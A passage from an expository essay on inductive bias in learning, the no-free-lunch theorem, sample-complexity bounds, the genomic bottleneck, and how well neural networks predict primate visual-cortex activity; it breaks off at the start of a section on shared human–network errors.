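Wolpert proved the general result in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (1996). It assumes finitely many possible inputs and two possible labels, with error defined as the share of labels that are wrong. If a training set leaves some inputs out, any learning algorithm's error on those inputs is exactly 1/2 when averaged over all possible labellings with equal weight. The version in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) gives an average error of (k − 1)/k for k possible labels, so a learner choosing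 among ten labels would be wrong 90% of the time on average.

Scientists often choose between algorithms by cross-validation, which means testing each one on data held back from training and keeping the best. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, points out that the theorem implies keeping the worst would do equally well on average over all possible problems. Because no scientist would do that, Wolpert infers that scientists share an assumption about which problems the world contains, although no one has managed to write it down.

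To do better than chance on new cases, a learner needs assumptions that suit the problems it meets. These assumptions are called its inductive bias, and a brain needs one as much as a program does.

Zador (2019) cites the theorem in *A critique of pure learning* and ends by arguing that only a machine structured much like a brain could match human abilities. The theorem is not enough to establish that conclusion, because it applies equally to all learners and so cannot show that one bias is harder to build than another. Sterkenburg and Grünwald also observe that its equal weighting amounts to assuming that learning is impossible, since each untried bowl is then a coin toss whatever the earlier bowls were like.

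Wolpert regards the equal weighting as a tool for proving things, not as a description of the world. He also warns that showing that real problems have patterns does not show that a particular algorithm suits those patterns. Only experiments can settle whether artificial networks have a suitable bias.

### How a bias saves examples

A simple bound shows how assumptions can replace data. In *Understanding Machine Learning*, Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014) consider a learner with a finite list H of hypotheses, each a complete rule for labelling inputs. The learner sees m random examples and picks any hypothesis that labels them all correctly.

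Call a hypothesis bad if its true error rate is above ε. A bad hypothesis labels one random example correctly with probability at most 1 − ε, so it survives all m examples with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, which is no more than e^(−εm). There are at most |H| bad hypotheses, so the chance that any of them survives is at most |H|e^(−εm). To keep that chance below δ, it is enough to have

m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

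Suppose we want to be at least 95% sure (δ = 0.05) that the learner's error rate is at most 10% (ε = 0.1). With 2^1000 hypotheses, the formula gives (693.1 + 3.0) / 0.1, or about 6,960 examples. With 2^100 hypotheses, it gives (69.3 + 3.0) / 0.1, or about 720. Halving the number of hypotheses reduces the number of examples needed by about seven.

The saving depends on the list still containing a correct hypothesis, which the proof assumes. If the bias has ruled out every correct hypothesis, the learner can't find one however much data it gets. The proof also assumes that the training examples and the later test cases are independent draws from the same source.

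A good built-in assumption reduces the amount of data a network needs to learn a task. A network without it can make up the difference with more data, but only if that data exists and someone can afford to train on it.

### Counting the weights in a convolution

Convolution is a bias whose size is easy to calculate. A 32×32-pixel colour image has three values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers in total. Suppose a layer turns it into 16 feature maps, each 32×32, or 16,384 numbers in total, with a border of zeros added around the image so that the maps don't shrink.

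| Design of the layer | Calculation | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Every input connects to every output | 3,072 × 16,384 | 50,331,648 |
| Each output sees a 3×3 patch, with its own weights | 27 × 16,384 | 442,368 |
| Each output sees a 3×3 patch, with shared weights | 27 × 16 | 432 |

Connecting each unit only to a small patch cuts the number of weights 114-fold, and sharing those weights across all 1,024 positions cuts it another 1,024-fold. If this layer were the whole learner and each weight took 32 bits, the bound above would give about 11 billion examples for the fully connected version and about 96,000 for the convolution.

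The cortex has mostly local wiring, which gives it something like the saving that convolutional networks get from local connections. It doesn't share weights, so it can't get the larger saving from weight sharing in the same way, though it may get some of the benefit by growing every patch under the same rules.

### Vision transformers caught up

Transformers provided a test of whether data could make up for a weaker bias than a CNN's. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020) introduced the vision transformer, which applies the design of language models to patches of an image. *Neural World Models for Computer Vision* (2023) recounts that the vision transformer did worse than CNNs when both were trained on medium-sized datasets, as expected from its weaker bias. After training on much larger datasets of 14 million to 300 million images, it matched or beat the best CNNs. The 2020 paper concludes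 that "large scale training trumps inductive bias".

According to *Smaller, Faster, Cheaper* (2025), CNNs reached accuracy similar to that of vision transformers once engineers trained them with newer methods. The paper also describes DeiT, a follow-up that aimed to make vision transformers work with smaller datasets, partly by having them learn from another trained network. Accuracy therefore depends on more than the number of training images, and better training methods can replace some of the built-in assumptions that vision transformers lack.

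A vision transformer also starts with assumptions. *An Image is Worth More Than 16x16 Patches* (2024) lists three that a CNN has: nearby pixels are related, every location should be processed the same way, and small features combine into larger ones. A vision transformer drops the last and keeps weaker forms of the other two. When the researchers removed the assumption about nearby pixels by treating every pixel as a separate input, the results improved.

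A transformer can learn a property that engineers build into a CNN. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, reports that when an object moves across an image, a trained vision transformer can follow the shift more faithfully than a CNN. CNNs are designed to follow such shifts exactly, but distortions from coarse sampling prevent this in practice.

Wilson calls convolution a hard bias because it forbids some solutions. He recommends soft biases, which make some solutions less likely but still allow them if the data support them strongly enough. In one example, he fitted curves to points. A formula with powers up to x¹⁵ would normally overfit a small sample, so Wilson added a penalty that grows with the power. The formula then uses high powers only when they improve the fit enough to outweigh the penalty. Across several sample sizes and target curves, the penalized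 formula did as well as or better than both a quadratic and the same formula without the penalty.

These results are good evidence that a missing visual bias doesn't put an ability out of reach, since the gap closed within a few years. But images are plentiful, and each one contains some evidence that nearby pixels are related. Other biases would be harder to replace. Rats, for example, have an innate fear of the smell of foxes. A rat that had to learn this from experience would have few chances to do so, because any encounter with a fox could kill it.

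### Where the bound breaks down

The bound is nearly useless for predicting how much data a large network needs. At 32 bits for each of AlexNet's 60 million weights, the formula requires about 13 billion images to guarantee 90% accuracy, but AlexNet trained on 1.2 million and worked well on new photographs. The bound still holds, because it gives a number of examples that is enough for even the hardest problem, and a particular problem may need far fewer.

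Training can probably reach more than a small share of the functions that a network could represent, so the effective list of hypotheses is unlikely to be short. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) describes an experiment in which researchers replaced the labels in an image dataset with random ones and left the training settings unchanged. The networks still learned every training label. On new images from the ten-category dataset they were wrong 90% of the time, the error rate that the no-free-lunch theorem would predict for a world without patterns.

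The same kind of network does well with the true labels. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, conclude that even the list of reachable functions must be enormous, since it includes functions that fit pure noise. They also describe "double descent", in which enlarging a network can make its error on new data fall, then rise until the network is just big enough to fit the training data perfectly, and then fall again.

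This weakens Zador's argument that artificial networks need so much labelled data because they have so many parameters. His argument follows the textbook view that bigger models need more data to avoid overfitting, but in the second descent, a bigger network trained on the same data does better.

Wilson thinks an old theorem already covers these cases. Before seeing any data, give each hypothesis h a weight P(h), with all the weights adding up to at most one. With probability at least 1 − δ, every hypothesis then satisfies

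true error ≤ training error + √((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

where n is the number of examples. If hypotheses with short descriptions get more weight, ln(1/P(h)) is roughly the size in bits of the compressed network, multiplied by 0.69. Suppose a network compresses to 100,000 bits and trains on 1.2 million examples. With δ = 0.05, its true error is at most 17 percentage points above its training error, whether it has a million weights or a billion. Researchers have obtained meaningful guarantees of this type for language models.

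### What networks can represent and what they tend to learn

Around 1990, Cybenko and Hornik published proofs of versions of the universal approximation theorem. For any continuous function on a bounded range of inputs, and any tolerance, some network with a single hidden layer stays within that tolerance of the function everywhere in the range. People sometimes try to settle what networks can learn by citing this theorem.

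The theorem leaves open how big the network has to be. One crude construction for yes-or-no inputs uses a separate hidden neuron for each possible pattern, which for 100 inputs means 2^100 neurons, or about 10^30. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that gradient descent will find the right weights, or that the training data will be enough to distinguish the right function from the wrong ones.

Polynomials can approximate any continuous function too, but a learner that flexible still needs a basis for choosing among the functions that fit its data. Zador's example is the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8. Most people would continue it with 10, but the formula 2x + (4/3)(x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3)(x − 4) fits the same four numbers and continues with 42.

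Forecasters should give universal approximation very little weight. It shows that networks can approximate any continuous function that a brain computes. Serious critics rarely dispute this, but they doubt that networks will learn such a function from a realistic amount of data.

Neural networks seem to have a built-in tendency to choose simple answers. *Do Quantum Neural Networks have Simplicity Bias?* (2024) summarises work by Valle-Pérez and colleagues, who gave networks random weights and, without training them, looked at which yes-or-no functions they computed. Simple functions came up much more often than complicated ones.

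Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, found the same tendency in language models. They measured the complexity of a number sequence by the length of the shortest formula that generates it. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, gave exponentially higher probability to simpler sequences, and this preference was stronger in the larger versions. Even untrained models of the same design favoured simple sequences.

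In another experiment, they turned tables of data on airline delays and advertising clicks into images and trained CNNs on them. These images had no meaningful spatial structure, yet the CNNs generalised, and bounds based on compression accounted for most of their accuracy. The bias of a network designed for photographs is therefore also useful for very different kinds of data.

Fewer than one in a million bit strings of a given length can be shortened by 21 bits or more, so the no-free-lunch theorem averages almost entirely over noise. Real datasets compress a great deal, which helps to explain why the theorem has so little effect in practice.

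Sterkenburg and colleagues object that calling a network "simple" doesn't explain why it generalises. A rule's simplicity depends on the language used to describe it, since a rule that is short in one language can be long in another. Counting parameters doesn't avoid the problem. The family of curves sin(αx) has only one parameter, but adjusting α can match any pattern of yes and no labels on a well-chosen set of points, however large the set. Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no theorem linking the simplicity of an individual model, as opposed to a whole class of models, to good generalisation.

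Wilson's bound doesn't fully answer this, because it holds for any weights fixed in advance, including weights that favour very complicated functions. The explanation depends on the observation that networks that fit real data usually compress well in ordinary file formats. Forecasters can use this regularity without knowing why it holds, but it might fail in a field where nobody has tested it.

Nobody has measured a brain's simplicity bias in a comparable way. If brains and networks favour different functions among those that fit the same experience, they should make different mistakes on new cases.

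### The genomic bottleneck

A brain's inductive bias has to come through the genome, which holds 6.4 billion bits, or 0.8 gigabytes. This count is slightly more exact than Hammond's. Zador compares the genome's capacity with the size of a full wiring diagram. Picking one target among 10^11 neurons takes log₂(10^11), or about 37 bits, so listing the targets of 10^14 synapses would take 3.7 × 10^15 bits. That is nearly 600,000 times what the genome can hold, without recording the strength of each connection.

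The genome of the worm *C. elegans* is large enough to specify how all 302 of its neurons are wired. A complete table of which neurons connect to which needs at most about 90,000 bits, and the genome can hold 200 million. The human genome has room only for general rules about how to wire the brain, a limit that Zador calls the genomic bottleneck.

People draw nearly opposite conclusions from the genomic bottleneck. *Genomic Bottleneck, Neural Scaling, and the Emergence of Intelligence* (2024) argues that learning must make up for whatever heredity can't specify, so animals with a tighter bottleneck should depend more on experience. On this view, the bottleneck supports forecasters who expect most AI progress to come from a general learning method and enough data.

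Zador concludes instead that evolution has compressed an extremely good starting point into a small genome. In his view, most animal behaviour is innate. A colt, for example, walks within hours of birth. He describes two nested loops of learning, in which evolution adjusts the genome over generations and each animal adjusts its synapses over a lifetime. Training an artificial network has to replace both loops, so it is unfair to compare the data it needs with a child's experience alone.

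The arithmetic can't show which of these views is right, because it limits only the length of the innate instructions, not their effect. One of Zador's examples of a short rule is to find the network that plays Go as well as possible, given the rules of the game. Following that rule produces an expert Go player, even though the rule doesn't specify any of the network's wiring.

Zador also wrote in 2019 that artificial networks could not approach a four-year-old in language or reasoning. Language models have since far surpassed that level using ordinary transformers and huge amounts of text, so at least these abilities did not require a brain-like starting point.

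### Squeezing networks through a bottleneck

Shuvaev, Lachi, Zador and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, tested whether a small genome can encode a capable network. A small network represented the genome. It took the identities of two neurons in a larger network and output the strength of the connection between them. The researchers trained the large network briefly, fitted the small network to the resulting weights, used the small network to generate a new large one, and repeated the cycle.

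| Task | Compression | Accuracy at "birth" | Accuracy of an ordinary trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Small colour photographs | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |

So a short description can contain a lot of skill. Zador's 2019 essay also suggested that the bottleneck could lead to networks that learn rapidly, but the evidence for this is weaker. In the photograph experiment, the compressed networks performed better at the start, then improved along the same curve as networks that started from random weights.

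Transfer to new tasks was mixed. Networks "born" to read digits learned to recognise clothing slightly more slowly than blank ones. Transfer from the photographs to house numbers worked better. When the researchers transferred only the first layer, the network reached 50% accuracy after 3.2 passes through the data with weights from the small network, compared with 4.8 with directly copied weights. The bottleneck had apparently kept the general visual features and dropped some specific to the photographs.

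Unlike biology, the experiment writes learned weights back into the genome. This difference is important because animals can't pass on what they learn this way, and natural selection is much slower. The compression is also far smaller than the human brain's, which is nearly 600,000-fold, although a network for the video game BeamRider still played almost perfectly after about 3,500-fold compression.

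Later experiments used rules closer to those of development. *Stochastic Wiring of Cell Types Enhances Fitness by Generating Phenotypic Variability* (Lachi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) models a genome that sets only the average and spread of connection strengths between cell types, and each network draws its actual connections at random. At high compression, this method outperformed the one that fixes every connection. Performance at controlling simulated walking bodies fell off quickly at around 16 cell types, so a genome may have to supply a minimum amount of detail.

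*Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues, 2026) used a small network to generate the connections between repeated modules in a larger one. The task was to determine whether the last n digits of a string of zeros and ones contained an odd number of ones. The number of trainable parameters grew in proportion to the longest n with ordinary training, but stayed almost constant with the generating network. Networks with small modules were also less affected by random changes to their connections.

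*Activity-Dependent Plasticity in Morphogenetically-Grown Recurrent Networks* (2026) reports that networks grown by developmental rules had an 8.4-fold advantage in competence over randomly wired ones. The comparison included only 65 competent random networks, and the two groups had different weight distributions, so the exact figure may be unreliable.

Artificial networks don't have to pass through a bottleneck. Engineers can copy every weight of a trained model into its successor, whereas a child inherits none of its parents' learned synapses. Zador thinks the bottleneck may still be an advantage because it favours general rules over memorised detail, and the house-number result gives some support for this view.

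The genome is small, but evolution searched for hundreds of millions of years to find its contents. Its 0.8 gigabytes is an upper limit on the information evolution passed on, not on the computation needed to find something equally good. Engineers don't need to find the same instructions, though. They can look for any starting point that works, including one they get by training on far more text and images than a person could ever see.

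## Recordings: how well networks predict brain activity

A network that trains on enough images can do without many built-in assumptions, but it might still represent them very differently from a brain. Neuroscientists test this by showing the same images to an animal and a network and comparing the activity inside them. They usually measure neural predictivity, which is how well the activity of the network's units predicts that of the animal's neurons.

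### Fitting a network to a neuron

Many later studies follow the method of Yamins, Hong and colleagues (2014), in *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex*. The team implanted electrodes in two macaques and recorded from 168 sites in IT and 128 in V4, the area that supplies most of IT's input. The monkeys saw 5,760 images, each for a tenth of a second. Every image showed an object, such as a chair or a face, against an unrelated background, and the object's size, position and angle varied widely. A site's response to an image was its average firing rate between 70 and 170 milliseconds after the image appeared.

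The network then receives the same images, and the researchers note how active each unit in one of its layers becomes. For each site in the brain, they look for the weighted sum of unit activities that comes closest to the recorded responses:

predicted response = b + w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ

Here u₁ to uₙ are the activities of the units. Suppose the best fit for one site has a baseline b of 5 spikes per second and weights of 3 on one unit and 1 on another. If an image produces activities of 2 and 4 in these units, the predicted response is 5 + (3 × 2) + (1 × 4) = 15 spikes per second.

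With enough units, some set of weights would match almost any list of responses by chance. The researchers therefore fit the weights on some of the images and test the predictions on others. The score is the share of the variance in a site's responses that the predictions account for.

Even a perfect model couldn't explain 100% of the variance in a neuron's responses, because the neuron responds a little differently each time the same picture is shown. Researchers estimate how much of the variance is noise by showing each picture repeatedly. If 80% of a site's variance is repeatable and the predictions account for 40% of the total, the corrected score is 40/80, or 50% of the explainable variance. The score for a brain area is usually the median over its sites.

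Some researchers instead report the correlation between predicted and actual responses. Squaring the correlation gives the share of variance explained, so a correlation of 0.7 is equivalent to a score of 49%.

### The founding results

Yamins and colleagues began with almost 6,000 small CNNs that differed in 57 settings, including the number of layers and the range of the random filter weights. Networks that were better at telling the object categories apart also tended to predict IT better. The correlation was 0.55 for networks with randomly chosen settings and 0.78 for networks found by a search for high accuracy. The most accurate networks from that search predicted IT as well as networks that another search had selected for predicting IT.

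They then built a larger network, choosing its design by its accuracy on a separate set of objects. Its top layer predicted 48.5% of the explainable variance in IT, nearly twice as much as the best earlier model. The layer below predicted 51.7% in V4, better than the top or bottom layer. The researchers didn't use the recordings to build the network, only to fit the final weighted sums.

Yamins and colleagues tested whether category information alone could predict activity in IT, using a hypothetical model that had the correct category labels. This model predicted IT better than chance but significantly worse than the network did, and it explained almost none of the variance in V4. The network therefore shared something with the visual cortex beyond getting the right answers. This is good evidence that some of the brain's visual code follows from the task, since engineers arrived at something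 similar without copying the brain.

*Brain-Score* (Schrimpf, Kubilius and colleagues, 2018) turned the method into a public ranking. It averaged a network's scores for predicting activity at 88 sites in V4, activity at 168 sites in IT and the pattern of people's errors in recognising objects. Accuracy on ImageNet had a correlation of 0.92 with the overall score among small, simple networks, but no significant relationship with it among networks that named more than 70% of ImageNet pictures correctly. The three highest-scoring networks included CORnet-S, a fairly shallow network with feedback loops, but not the most accurate network in the comparison, which got 82.9% right.

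### A plateau in brain fit

The networks in Brain-Score differed in many ways, so it was hard to tell why the relationship had weakened. Gokce and Schrimpf (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, trained more than 600 networks under controlled conditions, varying their size, design and amount of training data. They fitted one curve to the match with brain recordings and another to the match with primate behaviour. The table gives values calculated from those curves, where 1 is the best score that noise allows. The last row extrapolates far beyond the networks they trained.

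| Arithmetic operations used in training | Match with brain areas | Match with behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| 10²¹ | 0.45 | 0.54 |
| 10²⁴ | 0.47 | 0.69 |

The curve for brain areas levels off at 0.48, while the curve for behaviour keeps rising towards 1. Scaling up a network can therefore make it behave more like a primate without making its units much better at predicting the activity of neurons.

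Network design mattered mainly when data was scarce. CNNs matched the brain fairly well even before training, and vision transformers reached about the same level as trained CNNs once they had seen many images. Vision transformers had also caught up in accuracy when given enough data, so convolution seems to help produce a brain-like code without being necessary for one.

A plateau could mean that the networks lack something the brain has, or that the test can't register further improvement. Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf (2026) found evidence for both in *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex*. They used eight sets of recordings, some from electrodes in macaques and others from human brain scans or sensors on or near the scalp. In every set, more pretraining stopped improving the fit. But using more images to choose the weights of the map from network to brain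 kept improving it, and made a larger difference than anything else they varied. In four of the eight sets, the fitted curve reaches a perfect score, but only when extrapolated.

On a macaque dataset with over 22,000 images, the ordinary linear map reached a correlation of 0.80 (roughly 64% of the explainable variance). A more flexible map, partly shared between animals, reached 0.85 (about 72%). Yamins and colleagues had left half of the variance unexplained, so some of that gap was probably due to a shortage of recordings rather than a difference between brains and networks.

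Gokce and colleagues also trained a vision transformer directly on brain recordings. Its average match rose only from 0.529 to 0.535, and its accuracy at naming pictures fell from 78.3% to 76.9%. Other networks showed the same small trade-off. If the brain's code contained a method for recognising objects that networks lacked, training on recordings might have improved their accuracy, but these experiments showed no such improvement.

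Most comparisons use whichever layer of a network fits best, which can hide differences in the other layers. *Do Vision Model See Like the Brain?* (Baghel, Dwivedi and colleagues, 2026) compared six CNNs and two vision transformers, layer by layer, with electrical recordings from the scalps of ten people. The early layers of both designs predicted the recordings about equally well. In the deep layers, the CNNs' predictions got much worse, while the transformers' did not. Even CORnet-S, whose layers are named after visual areas, stopped matching the recordings in the layer named after IT. Two transformers are a small sample, but these results give little sign that the likeness found with CNNs disappears in newer designs.

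### When the match gets worse

Averaging a neuron's activity over a tenth of a second also hides how the response develops. In 2019, neuroscientists at MIT divided the response into steps of ten milliseconds. Of 1,320 images of ten kinds of object, they found 266 that monkeys recognised much more easily than AlexNet did and 149 that were about equally easy for both. They then recorded from 424 sites in the IT cortex of two monkeys.

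Activity in the inferior temporal cortex (IT) took about 115 milliseconds to identify the object in an image as reliably as the monkey did when the image was easy for AlexNet, and about 145 milliseconds when it was hard for AlexNet. The first signals reached IT equally fast in both cases, so the extra 30 milliseconds came from further processing.

AlexNet predicted about 44% of the explainable variance in IT at 90 to 110 milliseconds, but less than 20% at 150 to 200 milliseconds. Noise is an unlikely cause of the drop, because the late responses were not especially noisy and the score corrects for noise. The researchers attribute the drop to feedback in the cortex, which AlexNet lacks and which changes the response after the first forward sweep. They also showed a scrambled picture straight after each image to interrupt this later processing. With brief exposures, the interruption impaired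 recognition more for the images on which AlexNet did poorly.

Feedback is a real difference between the ventral stream and AlexNet, but not a very fundamental one. Networks with more than 20 layers predicted the late responses better than AlexNet and similar eight-layer networks, by about six percentage points. A shallow network with loops also predicted them better. A loop that runs five times does the same arithmetic as five consecutive layers that share their weights, so engineers can replace feedback with extra layers, or they can add loops. The deeper networks also failed on fewer of the images. The images they still failed on took the monkeys even longer, which suggests that the extra layers replaced only part of what feedback does.

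How well networks predict brain activity also depends on what the animal is doing. Fide, Muzellec and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Driven Recurrent Demands Reduce ANN Alignment with Primate IT*, recorded from two monkeys while they either just looked at 1,320 images or had to identify the objects in them. The 38 networks tested, all built for recognising objects, predicted IT slightly worse during the task, although the researchers had expected them to do better. The drop was much larger at 170 to 200 milliseconds than at 70 to 100, which again points to feedback. Since the overall drop was modest, Fide and colleagues still consider recordings from passive viewing useful. Such recordings probably overstate the match between networks and brains a little, because most animals outside laboratories look at things for a reason.

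Some differences between brains and networks appear only when recent experience changes what an animal sees. After watching stripes drift to the right for half a minute, people see a stationary object slightly to the left of where it is. Yakubovskaya, Ramezanpour and colleagues (2026), in *The macaque IT cortex but not current artificial vision networks*, measured an average shift of 0.2 degrees. The position signals in macaque IT shifted in the same direction as people's judgements, although the image on the retina was unchanged. Ordinary networks, networks with loops and networks that process video encoded position accurately but did not show the shift.

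The shift appeared when the researchers applied a transformation derived from IT to the networks' features, so what the networks lack is easy to describe. The illusion is an error about an object's position, so a network without it isn't obviously less capable. The illusion could be a by-product of something useful, such as adjusting quickly to a moving scene, but someone would have to show that on a task.

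### Predicting the network from the brain

A network that contained a perfect copy of IT, plus thousands of units unrelated to monkey vision, would still get an excellent score, because the linear map could give the unrelated units a weight of zero. In *Reverse Predictivity*, Muzellec and Kar (2025) looked for such units by reversing the regression and using IT neurons to predict each unit of a network.

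Networks that predicted about half the variance in inferior temporal (IT) cortex often contained many units that could not be predicted from IT activity. When Muzellec and Kar predicted one monkey's IT neurons from another's, the predictions were about equally accurate in both directions. They conclude that networks represent images partly along dimensions that IT does not have. York University's *Rethinking brain-like artificial intelligence* (2026), a press release on the published version of the study, describes tests with 1,320 photographs and synthetic images, and 300 drawings, outlines and other stylised pictures of the same objects.

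The comparison between monkeys is a useful but incomplete check. Prediction works about equally well in both directions between two monkeys, as expected when their recordings have similar numbers of sites and similar noise. A network provides thousands of noiseless units and a recording only a few hundred noisy sites, which makes it easier to predict the brain from the network than the reverse. Some of the asymmetry may therefore come from how little of IT the electrodes sample.

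Behaviour provides separate evidence that the distinction is real. In *Beyond One-Way Mapping* (Muzellec and Kar, 2025), the network units best predicted from IT activity were better than the worst-predicted units at predicting which objects people and monkeys would recognise or confuse. The other units may hold visual details that primates ignore, or shortcuts that work on the training images. Shortcuts would matter to a forecaster if they failed on new kinds of image, but a regression on brain recordings can't show whether they would.

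### Small models of V4

A large network that predicts neurons well can be almost as hard to understand as the brain. *Compact deep neural network models of the visual cortex* (2026), published in *Nature*, describes an attempt to find simpler ones. The researchers built a large model of V4 by alternating between recording and training, then compressed it. According to Neuroscience News' *Mini-AI Decodes the Macaque Visual Brain*, the compressed models were about a thousandth of the original size, small enough to send by email, and predicted responses in macaques better than any large-scale system. They were also simple enough for the researchers to work out what some neurons do, including a group that detects dots.

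These models are small, which is some evidence that imitating one cortical neuron doesn't take an enormous network, at least for the responses of V4 neurons to pictures. The evidence is partial because the models don't cover how a neuron learns or how its chemistry changes over hours, and V4 is only a middle stage of vision.

Willeke, Restivo and colleagues (2026) found that neurons in V4 fall into groups whose members prefer the same visual features, and that these groups resemble the feature maps of artificial networks. Such grouping may give the cortex something like a CNN's feature maps without weight sharing.

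### Language models and the visual cortex

The same method works for language. Researchers give a model the sentences that a person hears or reads, then use the model's internal activity to predict the person's brain scans. Transformers predict activity in the brain's language areas well. Gokce and Schrimpf cite earlier work in which predictions of brain scans improved as models got larger.

Models trained only on text can also predict how the visual cortex responds to photographs. In *What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception*, Bavaresco, Klarić and colleagues (2026) used scans of eight people who had looked at the same 906 photographs. They had other AI systems describe each photograph in a sentence or two, then gave the descriptions to five language models. The people scanned never saw the descriptions.

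In areas of the visual cortex that respond to faces, bodies and places, the best language models predicted activity almost as well as networks that processed the photographs themselves. Longer, more detailed descriptions generally worked better than the short ones people had written. Models designed to capture the meaning of whole passages did better than models trained, like most chatbots, to predict the next word.

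This probably works because these visual areas respond largely to what is in a scene, and a good description lists much of the same information. It is less likely that people silently name what they see, because macaques don't have language and a comparison of human scans with macaque recordings found that language models also predict activity in macaque IT. Most of what the models explained in the human visual cortex was shared with the monkeys.

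This result may show that very different learners arrive at similar representations because they learn about the same world, which would encourage forecasters who expect a general learning method to be enough. Or it may show that the test is too easy. If a description of a train in a green landscape predicts activity in the visual cortex about as well as the photograph does, a high score is weak evidence that a system sees as a person does. Both readings are probably partly right, and the experiment can't distinguish between them.

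### What a good fit proves

Much of the match in these comparisons comes from fitting the linear map. *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human Inferior Temporal Cortex Well, After Training and Fitting* compared several network designs with human brain scans. Training the networks on object recognition improved their match with IT by 57%, and fitting them to brain data improved it by a further 124%. After both steps, all the designs did equally well. Every trained network had the features needed to match IT, but weighted them differently from the brain.

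A network can also predict activity in a brain area well without having any unit that behaves like that area. *Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity observed in artificial neural networks* examined units that respond mainly to one category, such as faces, and found that their responses were less stable than those of the brain's face, body and place areas. It also found that these units were neither necessary nor sufficient for predicting activity in those areas, because the map could predict it well from other units.

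Stricter maps reduce this problem. Arend, Han and colleagues matched single network units to single neurons, without combining units. They found many good pairs, and more in networks that were better at recognising objects, so regression doesn't create all of the similarity. But a map can be too strict, because even two brains of the same species don't match neuron for neuron.

Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2025), in *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms*, propose comparing networks with brains using only the narrowest set of maps that can accurately predict one animal's neural activity from another's. They apply these maps in both directions, from network to brain and from brain to network. A network passes if the comparison can't distinguish it from another animal.

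They first tried this on copies of a single network that differed only in their random starting weights and the order of their training data. Linear regression did only moderately well at predicting one copy from another, even though the copies were the same kind of system. This was because the signals in two copies were almost exact weighted sums of each other before the nonlinear function was applied, but not after. A map that undid the function, applied a linear fit and reapplied the function predicted much better. It also distinguished the network's layers better than linear regression or one-to-one matching did. A seven-layer network used as the map predicted about as well but made the layers harder to tell apart.

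Linear regression can therefore understate the similarity between networks and brains as well as overstate it. Using maps chosen in this way, Thobani and colleagues accurately predicted responses in mice and people and distinguished one brain area from another. Networks scored higher under their method if neighbouring units responded most to similar stimuli, as neighbouring neurons in the cortex do.

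How well a network appears to match the brain can depend on the measure. The large network of Yamins and colleagues explained 48.5% of the variance at a typical IT site. They also compared it with IT using representational similarity analysis, a method based on which pairs of images produce similar patterns across the whole population. By that measure, the fitted network came close to the limit set by noise.

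Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*, argue that researchers should judge networks against other brains instead of a perfect score. A network passes their test if its differences from individual animals are statistically indistinguishable from the animals' differences from each other, and not systematically larger. It also has to pass on behaviour.

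Current networks do much better by this standard than on raw scores. On commonly used recordings from macaque IT, they reach about 90% of the level at which one animal's recordings predict another's. They do about as well on human scans of people looking at natural scenes and on mouse visual cortex. But in the dorsomedial frontal cortex of monkeys, an area well outside the visual system, the best models fall far short of that level.

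When there are few animals, a network could pass the proposed test simply because there is too little data to detect a difference. Many macaque experiments use only two monkeys, which gives a single pair to compare. Feather and colleagues take the 90% figure as a reason to find harder tests, not as proof that anyone has explained vision.

### Shared representations and reachable abilities

If networks and brains share a representation, engineers can reproduce at least some of what evolution and childhood produce without knowing how either did it. That counts against the idea that artificial learners cannot acquire the brain's internal code, but it is much weaker evidence about how the brain acquired that code. *Misalignment Between Backpropagation and the Hierarchy of Brain Responses to Images* (2026) treats the match between network and brain activity as well established, and separately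 asks whether the brain has a counterpart to backpropagation's error signals.

Matching the brain's representations is also different from having its abilities. A compact model of V4 can predict the activity of V4 neurons extremely well without being able to name a single object, because nobody trained it to. Networks also kept getting better at recognising objects, and closer to primates in their behaviour, after their match with neurons had nearly stopped improving, so a plateau in that match does not limit what networks can do.

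Most of the recordings also concern object recognition, which networks already do well, so a forecaster learns little more about future AI from finding that they do it in a partly brain-like way. Suppose results like these had an 80% chance of appearing if networks could soon reach general human ability, and a 70% chance if they couldn't, since even a limited technology might solve vision as brains do. A forecaster who began by giving networks a 50% chance of reaching that ability soon would then raise it to only 53%.

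Recordings would be more informative about abilities that networks don't yet have. The poor match in the frontal cortex is the most relevant result here, because planning and deciding depend on frontal areas. But the models that matched poorly were not the language models of 2026, and a poor match might only mean that a model plans differently from the brain. The gap would support an argument about AI progress only if someone found a task that depends on the frontal activity the models failed to predict, and showed that networks keep failing at it as they get larger.

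## Behaviour: whether people and networks make the same mistakes

A network can predict neural activity well and still behave differently from a person, so psychologists also compare how people and networks respond to the same pictures. Behaviour is more relevant to forecasters than neural activity, because they are trying to predict what machines will be able to do.

If a network is as accurate as people are, that is only weak evidence that it uses the same method. Two students can get the same mark in arithmetic when one works out the sums and the other has memorised most of the answers. But they will make different mistakes, the first on long sums and the second on sums they haven't memorised. Shared mistakes are therefore better evidence, and a network that fails on the same pictures as people do probably relies on similar features.

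### Counting shared mistakes

*Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) introduced a measure of this overlap called error consistency. In the invented example below, a person and two networks each name eight out of ten pictures correctly.

| Picture | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
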